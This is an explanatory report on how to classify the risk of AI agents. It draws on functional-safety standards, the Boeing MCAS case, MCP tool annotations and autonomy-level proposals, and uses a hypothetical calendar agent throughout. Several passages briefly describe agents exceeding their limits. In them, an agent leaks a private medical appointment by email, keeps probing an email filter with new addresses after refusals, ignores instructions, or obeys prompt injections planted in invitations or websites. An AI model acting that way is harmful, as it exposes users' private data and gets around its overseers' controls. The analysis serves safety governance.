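|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Once in 10 demands | Once in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | Once in 100 demands | Once in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | Once in 1,000 demands | Once in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | Once in 10,000 demands | Once in 100 million hours |

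Aviation engineers follow ARP4761A, a set of guidelines from the standards body SAE International. They assess the functions of the whole aircraft first and then those of each system. They grade each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Under regulators' guidance, a major failure should happen less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one less than about once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one less than about once in a billion.

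SAE also publishes J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. These levels describe how the driver and the car divide the driving, so they don't measure harm. They also apply to the feature in use rather than to the car. One car might have a cruise control that only keeps its distance (Level 1), a motorway feature that also steers while the driver watches the road (Level 2), and a traffic-jam feature that drives by itself until it prompts the driver to take over (Level 3). Driving with all three off is Level 0. Calling this "a Level 3 car" is much the same mistake as calling a Reaper autonomous because it can land itself.

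### How this differs from the ICRC's list

The ICRC's list of critical functions is fixed and comes from a legal and ethical concern about the use of force. Safety engineers instead make a different list for each system and grade each function by the consequences of its failure.

The two methods can classify the same function differently. If a Reaper's automatic landing system fails and destroys the aircraft, the loss probably exceeds $10 million, so the failure is Catastrophic under MIL-STD-882E even if nobody is hurt. The ICRC does not count landing as a critical function. It also excludes decision-support systems from its definition of autonomous weapons, while MIL-STD-882E classifies a display that requires an immediate operator response as semi-autonomous, the second-highest category of control.

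Functional hazard analysis starts from functions that fail, so it can miss the ICRC's main worry, which would remain even if every weapon worked perfectly. An autonomous weapon that strikes a truck matching its target profile has done what its designers intended, even if the truck is full of fleeing civilians. An engineer could record those deaths as an accident, but would not foresee them by listing possible malfunctions.

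Grades are an advantage for AI agents because the effects of tool calls vary so much. But the severity table covers only health, property, money and the environment. If the calendar agent tells a colleague about a private medical appointment, the harm rates as Negligible at most. To score an agent's tools with the military matrix, a regulator would first have to add harms such as loss of privacy.

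Grades are also easier to dispute than a fixed list because they depend on an estimate of the worst credible outcome. The manufacturer often makes that estimate, and has to pay for more testing if it is high.

### How Boeing rated MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In October 2018 it activated wrongly on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a similar malfunction, killing another 157 people.

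In its functional hazard analysis, Boeing rated an unintended stabiliser movement by MCAS in normal flight as Major, the second-lowest of four grades. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, the Indonesian investigators, describes this analysis, and AirInsight quotes the report's main conclusions. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on its movement of the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation regulators, the JATR (2019), described this as an evolution "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system" and raised the possibility that poor communication was partly why nobody dealt with the consequences.

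A rating that is too low can also lead a manufacturer to skip the tests that would have exposed the mistake. According to AirlineRatings, the Indonesian investigators found that because of the lower classification, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees at low speed in a flight simulator, or look at what would happen if MCAS activated wrongly several times.

The *737 RTS Summary* (2022) from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists among other safety issues that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that it could reset and issue its command again. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) argues that this repetition gave a malfunctioning MCAS unlimited authority, so the failure should have been graded at least hazardous. This seems right, because a limit of 2.5 degrees per activation does not protect an aircraft if the software can keep activating, just as a limit of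 $100 per payment does not protect a bank account if an agent can make unlimited payments.

The rating also depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that they would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, compared the pilots' responses in the two accidents with the assumptions behind the hazard assessments. It found that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", as its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). A faulty sensor can set off several warnings at once, and *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents* quotes the board's conclusion that Boeing had not adequately considered how these would affect the crew.

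Functional hazard analysis is only partly to blame for this. MIL-STD-882E, which did not apply to this civil aircraft, calls for updating the analysis after a design change and discourages relying on training and procedures alone to prevent Catastrophic or Critical harm. When Boeing redesigned MCAS, it used the same method more carefully. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that Boeing had to explain how its assessments of the whole aircraft and of the individual systems fitted together, and how a separate analysis of component failures confirmed them.

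Still, the case shows a weakness in how aviation engineers rate severity. Boeing's "Major" rating combined how much harm the malfunction could do with how likely the pilots were to prevent it. The estimate about the pilots was wrong, so the severity rating was wrong too. The military matrix keeps the two apart, so a function that could kill everyone on board stays in the Catastrophic column however quickly people are supposed to respond. That is probably the safer choice for AI agents, since developers know even less about how attentively users will supervise them. But separating the two estimates would not have revealed how several warnings at once would confuse a crew, which is the kind of interaction that methods such as STPA look for.

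### What failure rates mean for a language model

To measure how often a function fails, an engineer must know what counts as a failure. This is easy for the cage door, because the arm either stops in time or it doesn't. It is much harder for the calendar agent. If two meetings clash and the agent moves the older one, some users will consider this a mistake and others will be grateful.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC discuss this problem in their technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report explains that in machine learning, the choice of training data replaces a written specification. Developers therefore have no list of required behaviours to test one by one.

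Developers also can't easily test an AI model's safeguards one by one. In conventional safety software, engineers usually give each risk its own safeguard, designed not to interfere with the others. But adding training examples to prevent one kind of mistake may also change how the model handles unrelated situations.

A program with a bug fails whenever the conditions that trigger the bug arise, rather than by wearing out as a bolt does. Even with a clear definition of failure, its failure rate therefore depends on how often those conditions arise. An agent that mishandles time zones might fail every day in one office and never in another. A language model adds some randomness because it can respond differently to the same request, but its failure rate still depends heavily on what people ask it to do.

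Suppose a developer settles on a definition anyway and tests the agent n times without a failure. If the true probability of failure were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true probability is below p, the developer needs this chance to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/p tests.

For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 1 would take about 30 clean tests and SIL 4 about 30,000. A developer can run 30,000 simulated calendar conflicts fairly cheaply, so the number of tests is not the main obstacle for these targets. The hourly targets would take far longer to test. SIL 3 would take 30 million clean hours, or about 3,400 years, and aviation's target for catastrophic failures would take about 340,000 years. Running thousands of copies at once would shorten this only if each copy met different situations.

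A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the tests resemble real use. The ICRC points out that even after billions of kilometres in simulation and millions on real roads, it is hard to know when a self-driving car has had enough testing. Conditions also change after the tests end, and some people will try to make an agent fail. If someone discovers that an oddly worded invitation makes the calendar agent forward all of its user's appointments, they can send that invitation every day, which makes the failure rate from testing a very poor guide to how often the agent will fail in use.

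The ICRC also distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how well people can foresee what it will do in a particular situation. An agent could handle 99.9 percent of conflicts well even if its user can't predict how it will handle the next one.

### Keeping the model out of the safety function

TR 5469 gives an example classification that groups technologies first by how well engineers can show they are safe. It does not assign language models a failure rate. Engineers can show that a Class I technology is safe using existing standards, while Class II requires additional methods. No known methods are enough for Class III. According to the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, deep-learning models, which include language models, most likely belong in Class II or III.

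The classification then considers where the AI is used:

- **Level A:** the AI runs inside a safety-related system, where it may or may not be able to make decisions automatically.
- **Level B:** developers use the AI only to build such a system.
- **Level C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **Level D:** the AI is separate enough to have no effect on the safety function.

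The report identifies no adequate requirements for Class III technology at Levels A, B or C. Engineers can apply the existing standards to any class of technology at Level D.

ISO and IEC are working on a successor, TS 22440, that will contain requirements as well as guidance. Engineers are to use it together with existing functional-safety standards, according to the project entry for Part 1 (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*). Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*). ISO (2024) has already published a separate specification for road vehicles, PAS 8800, with a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI.

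Practitioners seem to want such rules even though they disagree about when AI belongs in a safety function. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), Michael Kindermann, who heads functional safety at a German sensor manufacturer, expects that anyone who used AI for safety today would have to justify the risk after an accident. But he adds that he may one day have to justify leaving it out. He says the TS 22440 group aims to bring the habits of functional safety to AI developers, who sometimes "put some data into a system and cheer" if it behaves nicely.

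For now, the scheme in TR 5469 favours putting a simple, fully specified program between the model and anything it could harm. TR 5469 is about physical harm and damage to property or the environment, so it would not normally cover the calendar agent, but the same design would work there. A filter could block every email to an address outside the company. That rule is a specification, unlike "resolve conflicts sensibly", so a developer can test the filter and count its failures.

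The model's behaviour would still matter. TR 5469's example of Level C is an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. Suppose the filter misses one forbidden email in 1,000. If the agent attempts one such email a month, one will get out about every 83 years, but if it attempts 1,000 a day, about one will get out every day. Even more might get out if the agent tried a different form of address after each refusal, since it would in effect be searching for the filter's bugs. The filter would not stop the email telling a colleague about a private medical appointment, because the colleague's address is inside the company.

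## The function-by-function view of AI agents: classify tools and actions

The function-by-function view classifies an agent's tools, or the actions that the tools make possible, and attaches stricter controls to the riskier ones. A classification of models would treat two agents alike if they used the same language model, even if one could only use a calculator and was close to harmless, while the other had access to a company's bank account and could empty it.

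### Why classify actions

The main argument for this view is that developers can enforce rules at the tool call. An application usually receives the model's request before the tool runs. If payments are in a high-risk class, a few lines of code can hold every payment until a person approves it. If only the agent as a whole were labeled "high-risk", the developer would not know where to put that code.

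Classifying actions also lets one agent have different amounts of freedom in different tasks. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the software company Dayos did this for its own IT support. An agent reads every ticket that employees file. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. This produced three tiers:

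| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the ticket with the employee who filed it. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Releases of software to live systems, security changes | Nothing |

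A single label for this agent would either have kept engineers busy with password resets or let the agent change security settings.

Dayos shows that a company can run such a scheme, and it reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it gives no error rates, so the case doesn't establish that the scheme is safe. Dayos also assumes that a password reset is fully reversible, which is doubtful because an impostor who requests one may read everything in the account before Dayos locks it again.

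Another advantage is that the classes can stay valid when the model changes. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to build a prototype with the most capable model and then test whether smaller, cheaper models do well enough. A payment is just as hard to recover after such a change, although the agent may pay the wrong person more or less often.

Actions are also easier to understand than models. A manager who knows nothing about machine learning can still decide whether software should be allowed to delete customer records.

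### What the existing schemes measure

There is no standard way to sort tools. The experts at NIST's workshop identified seven approaches. They suggested sorting tools by:

- what action the tool enables
- what it can access, and whether it can write as well as read
- how severe and how reversible the possible harm is
- how reliable the tool is, and how reliably a model uses it
- what form its use takes, such as text or commands to a robot
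- how easily people can monitor its effects
- how much discretion the agent has in using it

Some participants wanted to combine several of these. NIST's report includes a grid that combines a tool's permissions with how far the developer can trust the environment, and gives an example for each cell:

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | Looking up documents to answer a question | Using one particular application | Writing code in a trusted repository |
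| **Untrusted** | Researching a topic on the web | Operating a web browser | Operating a whole computer |

The calendar agent probably belongs in the middle column, but its row depends on who can write to the calendar. The environment is fairly trustworthy if only colleagues can, but not if anyone can send an invitation that appears there. Changing one setting in the mail system could therefore move the agent to a different cell, even though its tools stay the same.

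OpenAI's guide has a simpler scheme. Developers rate each tool's risk as low, medium or high, based on factors such as whether it can write, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The rating then triggers an automatic response. Before a high-risk call, for example, the application might run extra checks or ask a person.

The guide does not explain how to combine these factors. A non-refundable payment of $5 is irreversible but trivial, while a transfer of $10,000 between two accounts of the same company is large but easy to undo. Two careful developers could disagree about which is riskier. This matters little if each developer rates only their own tools, but a regulator who wanted consistent ratings across developers would need a rule for combining the factors.

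IMDA separates the factors that make a mistake worse from those that make it more likely. The first group includes sensitive data, write access and irreversible actions, and the second includes complex tasks and the agent's freedom to choose its own steps. Access to outside systems is in both groups, because an agent can leak data to them and receive malicious instructions from them.

IMDA illustrates reversibility with two actions that are also the calendar agent's main ones. An agent that schedules a meeting by mistake can easily reschedule it, but an agent that emails people outside the organisation cannot take the message back. IMDA adds that some actions, such as entering into a contract, are hard to reverse because they create obligations.

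### Labels on tools in MCP

MCP, the standard through which many agents find their tools, has a labelling scheme of its own. The developer of a tool may attach up to four yes-or-no hints about its behaviour, which Model Context Protocol defines as follows:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool does not modify its environment.
- `destructiveHint`: the tool may make destructive changes, as opposed to only adding things.
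- `idempotentHint`: repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool may interact with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does.

The second and third hints apply only to tools that modify something. If the developer leaves out all the hints, the application should assume that the tool makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

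The main use of the hints is to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, as Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, explain on the Model Context Protocol blog. An application might run a read-only tool automatically but show a warning before a destructive one. Here is how a developer could honestly label the calendar agent's tools:

| Tool | Read-only? | Destructive? | Safe to repeat? | Open world? |
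|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Only if outsiders can add events |
| `update_event` | No | Yes, it overwrites the old details | Yes, setting the same time twice changes nothing more | No, if the calendar is internal |
| `send_email` | No | Arguably not, since it only adds a message | No, the recipient gets a second email | Yes |

With these labels, an application that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would ask before the agent moves a meeting, which the user could move back, but not before it sends an email, which the user can't unsend. If the developer had left `send_email` unlabelled, the application would have treated it as destructive and asked first, so in this case accurate labels protect the user less than no labels would.

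"Destructive" and "irreversible" mean different things. Deleting a file with no backup is both, while sending an email destroys nothing but is irreversible. To cover actions like sending an email, an application could also ask the user before any call that writes to the outside world, or MCP could add a hint for reversibility.

The hints are underused in practice. Hungerford and colleagues report that many developers leave them out, and that applications vary in how strictly they assume the worst when hints are missing. No application lets users filter tools by their hints or shows the hints when it asks for approval. GitHub, the code-hosting company, offers a read-only mode similar to such a filter, and about 17 percent of its users turn it on.

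Several proposals would add more labels. One, from GitHub and OpenAI, would mark how sensitive data is and how far to trust it. An interest group is considering six proposals together, according to the Model Context Protocol page that describes the group's mission. None of them made it into the July 2026 version of the standard, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in that version, does not mention the hints. Doshi and colleagues would go further and require every MCP server to label each tool with what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether anyone has verified its outputs.

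Hungerford and colleagues sensibly suggest testing any new label by asking whether an application would behave differently because of it. The same test is useful for risk classes in general. If a regulator divides tools into five classes but developers treat the top two identically, four classes would be enough.

Labels also need to be true, and a malicious developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only.

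### Tools or capabilities?

These schemes all classify tools, which may be the wrong thing to classify. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, point out that many tools do the same thing. There are at least four popular services for searching the web, and a rulebook with an entry for each would soon be out of date. Conversely, one tool provider can enable many different actions. GitHub's MCP server, for instance, lets an agent both read proposed code changes and make its own.

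Khoo and colleagues, two of whom work for Singapore's government technology agency, instead classify capabilities, meaning the actions a system can carry out autonomously with its tools. Their list includes planning, searching the internet, running code, managing files and making business transactions. Another capability, "official communication", is very close to a critical function in the ICRC's sense. It means publishing messages that formally represent an organisation to outsiders, without human oversight. If a person approves each message, the system does not have this capability, just as a weapon is not autonomous if its operator picks every target.

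An organisation that uses this framework goes through four steps:

1. List the system's capabilities.
2. Look up the risks of each capability in a shared register, along with risks that apply to any agent.
3. Score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood in the organisation's own setting.
4. Apply the recommended controls to every risk that reaches the organisation's thresholds.

Khoo and colleagues apply this method to two imaginary agents. The first searches the web and writes research reports. The register lists 38 risks for it, one of which is that a malicious website could plant instructions in what the agent reads. This risk scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, above the company's thresholds of 3 and 4. Nine other risks qualify, and the ten together require 17 controls. The second agent builds and deploys simple web apps. Of its 48 risks, 25 qualify.

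The coding agent seems riskier, but these totals exaggerate the difference. The coding agent's hypothetical company set the likelihood threshold at 3 instead of 4, so its total includes some risks that would not have counted for the research agent. Khoo and colleagues say this partly explains the higher number. Organisations that choose their own thresholds can match the controls to their appetite for risk, but their results are then not directly comparable.

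Capabilities are also harder to check than tools. A tool has a name, so software can detect whether the model has called it, but someone has to judge whether a particular email "formally represents" the organisation. A regulator could define the classes by capability, but a developer would still need to translate them into checks on tools and their inputs.

### Which actions need a person's approval

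Several organisations have written something close to a list of critical functions, though they do not use the term. They list the actions for which an agent should need human approval:

| Organisation | Actions that need approval |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments |
| IMDA | High-stakes actions, irreversible actions (such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments), unusual behaviour, and anything else the user chooses |
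| Stanford University | External communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, deployments and updates to official records |

The last row comes from Stanford University's *Know Your Risks*, which gives staff and students rules for using agents.

The lists overlap a good deal. All of them include spending money, and IMDA's and Stanford's also include deletions. This overlap is modest evidence that people can agree on a core of critical actions, much as governments could agree on selecting and attacking targets.

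However, the lists disagree about the calendar agent. Emailing a colleague would need approval under IMDA's list, because an email can't be taken back, but not under Stanford's, which covers only external communications. Yet the user may want to keep a medical appointment from colleagues more than from anyone else.

OpenAI's guide also recommends human oversight of risky actions only until developers gain confidence in the agent's reliability. Better reliability would not resolve the ICRC's concern about weapons, and it might not resolve concerns about some agent actions either. For example, someone may want to decide personally whether to tell a colleague about an illness, even if the agent would make the same choice.

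### Adapting the ICRC's method in five steps

None of these schemes uses the ICRC's method, which starts from what a person needs to know and decide. The five steps below illustrate one way to adapt it to AI agents and are not an established procedure.

**1. The interest to protect.** For weapons, this is mainly the lives of people the law protects. The calendar agent could harm at least three interests: the user's privacy, the user's right to decide what is said in their name, and the time of everyone who attends the meetings.

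The second step is to list the agent's functions. The calendar agent reads the calendar, decides how to resolve a conflict, changes events and sends emails. The tool list would omit the decision, because the model makes it without calling a tool.

The third step is to find the functions that determine who or what is affected, and those that produce the effect. For a weapon, these are selecting a target and attacking it. In the calendar agent, `update_event` and `send_email` produce the effects. The model does the selecting when it fills in those tools' inputs, such as which meeting to move, whom to email and what to write.

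Most labels describe only the second kind of function. MCP's hints, for example, are the same whether the user typed the recipient's address or the model chose it. This difference is like the one between a missile that locks on to a target its pilot picked and one that searches for its own. To classify a tool call in the ICRC's way, a regulator needs to know whether a person or the model chose each input.

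**4. Ask which of these functions run without a human after activation.** The calendar agent activates each time the user edits the calendar. In Doshi and colleagues' example, the user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent asks whether it may move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues and reveals details of the appointment. The user approved the new time, but the agent chose the email's wording alone, so by this test it performed only the email autonomously.

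**5. Attach limits.** The limits that the ICRC proposes for weapons have fairly natural counterparts here. The numbers in this table are only examples:

| What the ICRC would limit | A similar limit for the calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Type of target | It may email only people who attend the meeting that it is moving |
| Duration and area | Its permission to send email ends with the working day, and it may change only the user's own calendar |
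| Scale | It may send one email per attendee for each change, and no more than 20 a day |
| Situation | It must stop and ask if the conflict involves an entry marked private or someone outside the company |
| Supervision | Each email waits in an outbox for five minutes, during which the user can cancel it or pause the agent |

For an agent that spends money, the limit on scale would be a budget that caps the total as well as each payment.

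It might be better to ban some functions instead, as Dayos does with its top tier. The user of the calendar agent might never want it to accept a job interview or sign up for a paid event.

Software outside the model should enforce all these limits. IMDA prefers access controls that block a call over instructions telling the model not to make it. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" such instructions.

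### Scoring the calendar agent

The five steps identify critical functions but do not rank them. The military matrix from MIL-STD-882E can do that by combining severity with control, once its severity grades cover harms such as loss of privacy. One possible set of grades is:

- **Catastrophic:** death, or lasting harm to a large number of people.
- **Critical:** lasting harm to someone that nobody can undo, such as the disclosure of a medical condition.
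- **Marginal:** harm that people can repair at some cost, such as a missed meeting with a client.
- **Negligible:** an inconvenience that someone can fix in a few minutes.

If the agent works in an ordinary office, asks the user nothing after activation and has none of the limits above, all its functions fall in the matrix's "autonomous" category, because nothing reliably intervenes before harm occurs. A lower index means stricter requirements.

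| Tool | What the model chooses | Critical function? | Worst credible outcome | Severity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | Nothing, since the tool always lists every event | No | An event is missing from the list, so the agent double-books the user and a client meeting falls through | Marginal | 3 |
| `update_event` | Which event to change, and how | Yes, if other people attend the event | The agent moves a client meeting and the client turns up to an empty room | Marginal | 3 |
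| `send_email` | Recipients, timing and wording | Yes | Colleagues learn about the user's medical condition | Critical | 1 |

The verdicts and the scores give different information. Reading the calendar has the same score as changing it, because a wrong list of events can lead to the same lost meeting. But reading isn't a critical function, since the agent chooses nothing by reading and affects nobody until it acts. A regulator would want developers to test `list_events` about as well as `update_event`, but would have no reason to require a human decision for `list_events`.

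The scores also help compare safeguards for `send_email`:

| Arrangement | Severity | Control category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes freely and nothing checks its emails | Critical | Autonomous | 1 |
| An independent filter has time to block each email | Critical | Semi-autonomous | 2 |
| A person must send each email, and several independent safeguards also cover the hazard | Critical | Redundant fault tolerant | 3 |
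| The agent can only fill in a fixed message with the meeting's name and new time | Marginal | Autonomous | 3 |

The fixed message does as well as human approval combined with several other safeguards, and it interrupts nobody. It works by reducing the harm an email can do. The worst outcome is probably that a client gets the wrong time. But an agent limited to this message can't negotiate, and negotiating was a large part of the reason for using an agent instead of a fixed program.

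These scores depend heavily on the grades and the setting. Under the military's original grades, the disclosure would be Negligible and `send_email` would get a 4. If the same agent managed appointments at a hospital, moving the wrong one could delay a patient's treatment and cause permanent injury. The severity of `update_event` would then rise to Critical and its index would become 1.

### Where the analogy with weapons breaks down

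The ICRC can use the same two critical functions for every weapon because all weapons do harm by force. But an agent's critical functions depend on which interest a regulator wants to protect. If the interest is colleagues' time, `update_event` is critical and a polite email hardly matters. If it is the user's privacy, `send_email` is critical. If the user does not want the company that runs the model to see their medical appointments, even reading the calendar is critical, because the harm is complete once `list_events` has run.

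A regulator could respond by protecting every interest at once, but then almost every function would be critical to someone.

Agents also have no common body of law comparable to the laws of war. The rules for an email that an agent sends might come from data protection law, contract law or an employer's policies, depending on the email, and these differ between countries and companies.

An organisation can fill this gap for itself. Stanford had already sorted its data into risk classes, with special treatment for health information, and it aligned its tiers for AI systems with those classes. It only had to decide which interests matter at Stanford, and it had already done so. The five steps therefore seem more promising for a university, a bank or a hospital than for a single law about all agents. A regulator could also apply them to one sector at a time, starting with sectors that already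 have detailed rules, such as medicine and finance.

Weapons and AI agents also differ in who gets hurt. The ICRC's limits mostly protect people other than the weapon's user, so it would make no sense to let the user waive them. An agent's mistakes often hurt its own user, who may reasonably prefer speed to safety. IMDA suggests that users could set some of the boundaries themselves, such as the largest purchase an agent can make without their approval. But the calendar agent's user can waive only their own protection, not that of a client who never agreed to the risk of turning up to an empty room.

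The most serious problem may be that the critical class would be too large. The ICRC's test picks out a small group because very few machines select and attack targets. But most AI agents are useful because they choose something and then act on it, so a test for choosing and acting without a human would catch a large share of them, from agents that book restaurants to agents that trade shares. The classification would then have to rely mostly on the severity scores and the limits.

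It is also not known how well any of these schemes predicts harm. Khoo and colleagues leave testing the risks and controls in their register to future work. Such a test would be fairly simple in principle. Researchers would classify the tools of many agents in advance, record what went wrong over the following year, and check whether the high-risk tools caused serious incidents more often per call.

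## The whole-system view: classify by autonomy level or intended use

The whole-system view gives each agent a single classification, based on either how independently it works or what people use it for. A table of scored tools helps developers write checks, but it doesn't establish who is accountable for the agent as a whole.

### Why give the whole agent one label

Legal duties have to be assigned to someone, and *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the European think tank interface, explains how Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this. If a car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible instead of the person in the driver's seat. If the law had made one company responsible for steering and another for braking, people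 would have to find out which function had failed before they knew whom to blame.

This problem is worse for AI agents, because one company may train the model, another write the software around it, and several more supply the tools. Soder and colleagues would group everyone on the developer's side together, so that an injured person does not have to trace the fault through all of them.

A single label is also easier to read. A hospital choosing between two agents can compare two levels much faster than two lists of forty scored tools.

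The best argument for this view is that examining individual tool calls can miss an agent's planning. Suppose the calendar agent emails a colleague to ask about Thursday, waits a day for the answer, and then moves two other meetings to make room. Each tool call looks ordinary, and none of them shows the plan. An agent that plans one step ahead and one that plans a month ahead could have the same tools and get the same scores. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest testing the planning of highly autonomous agents more rigorously, which means testing the agent as a unit.

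### Five levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by what the user still has to do. The last column of the table applies their levels to the calendar agent.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | A calendar agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and asks for help when needed | Suggests free times when the user asks |
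| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Drafts emails to colleagues while the user phones the client |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback, but cannot take over directly | Asks which meeting matters more, then makes the changes |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent | Proposes 3 p.m. and waits for a yes or no |
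| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | Moves the meeting and emails everyone |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy level, and that it does not simply rise with the agent's ability. Their example is an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. A user asks it about the economic impact of generative AI. At Level 1, the user decides what to look up and the agent suggests search terms. At Level 5, the same agent delivers a finished report.

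In Doshi and colleagues' example, the calendar agent is at Level 4 when it asks to move the meeting and closer to Level 5 when it writes the email. Labeling the whole agent "Level 4" would be reasonable, but it would imply that the user had approved the consequential actions, even though the user never saw the email that revealed the medical appointment.

The levels don't measure harm either, since an agent with only a calculator is harmless even at Level 5. Moving an agent down a level may also reduce the risk only slightly. Some AI companies treat an agent's ability to earn money on its own as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues point out that a Level 4 agent that can earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as a Level 5 agent that needs no click.

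Under one proposal, an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit the agent along with evidence that it stays at or below that level. A new tool could invalidate the certificate, so an agent that uses MCP servers with changing tool lists might need frequent renewals.

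The certifying body would also need a way to measure an agent's autonomy level. Feng and colleagues sketch a test in which the agent first works without help. If it doesn't succeed often enough, a user gives approvals, then advice, and so on until it does. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed.

This seems to confuse independence with competence. A calendar agent that never consults anyone and handles a third of all conflicts badly might fail the first round and get a lower level, although in real use it would act entirely alone. A regulator would be more interested in what the agent does without asking, whether or not it does it well.

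### Profiles with several dimensions

One way to improve on a single number is to use several. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe each agent by four properties, graded from 0 to 5:

- **Autonomy** is how far the agent can act without outside direction or control.
- **Efficacy** is how much it can change its environment, and how consequential that environment is.
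- **Goal complexity** ranges from one simple goal to goals that the agent breaks into many subgoals and balances against one another.
- **Generality** is the range of tasks it can handle.

The grade for efficacy comes from a matrix. An agent that can only observe gets 0. For other agents, the matrix is equivalent to adding two scores. The first is 1, 2 or 3 for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact. The second is 0 if the environment is simulated, 1 if the agent acts on the world through people, and 2 if it acts on physical objects directly.

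Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded the first four systems in this table. The last row is an estimate by the same criteria.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
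| The calendar agent | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same level of autonomy, but AlphaGo can only win or lose a board game, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet can operate a computer. The extra dimensions are useful because autonomy alone doesn't distinguish the two systems.

But the calendar agent's efficacy is hard to grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's middle category is for systems that influence the world only through human intermediaries, and their top category is for those that handle tangible objects. Sending an email or moving money fits neither, because no person has to carry out the action and nothing tangible moves. This is a serious gap, because most of what AI agents do is like this. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a starting point and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could improve it.

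A profile also needs guidance on how to use its four numbers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each a separate use. Higher autonomy calls for closer monitoring, higher efficacy for stronger safety measures, and higher goal complexity for better ways to check whether the agent is pursuing the right goal. Generality indicates whether rules for one sector are enough. These uses are sensible, but a regulator who wanted a single "high-risk" class would still have to decide which combinations belong in it.

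Researchers also disagree on the dimensions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses five, including the ability to learn and to stay consistent over time, and notes that the term "agent" has no standard definition.

### Levels as a guide to liability

Soder and colleagues propose levels for a narrower purpose, to help courts decide who pays when an agent causes harm. Their five levels depend on how general the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside tools and environments. At Levels 1 to 3, liability would mostly fall on the user, who is clearly in charge. At Levels 4 and 5, it would shift towards the developer. For Level 5, lawmakers might consider strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution.

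This would give developers a reason to build in controls. A company that didn't want the liability of a Level 5 agent could add an approval step for payments and sell a Level 4 agent instead. But if less control always meant less liability, users could carelessly deploy the most autonomous agents and let someone else pay for the damage. Soder and colleagues therefore think users should keep some responsibility for choosing and overseeing an agent.

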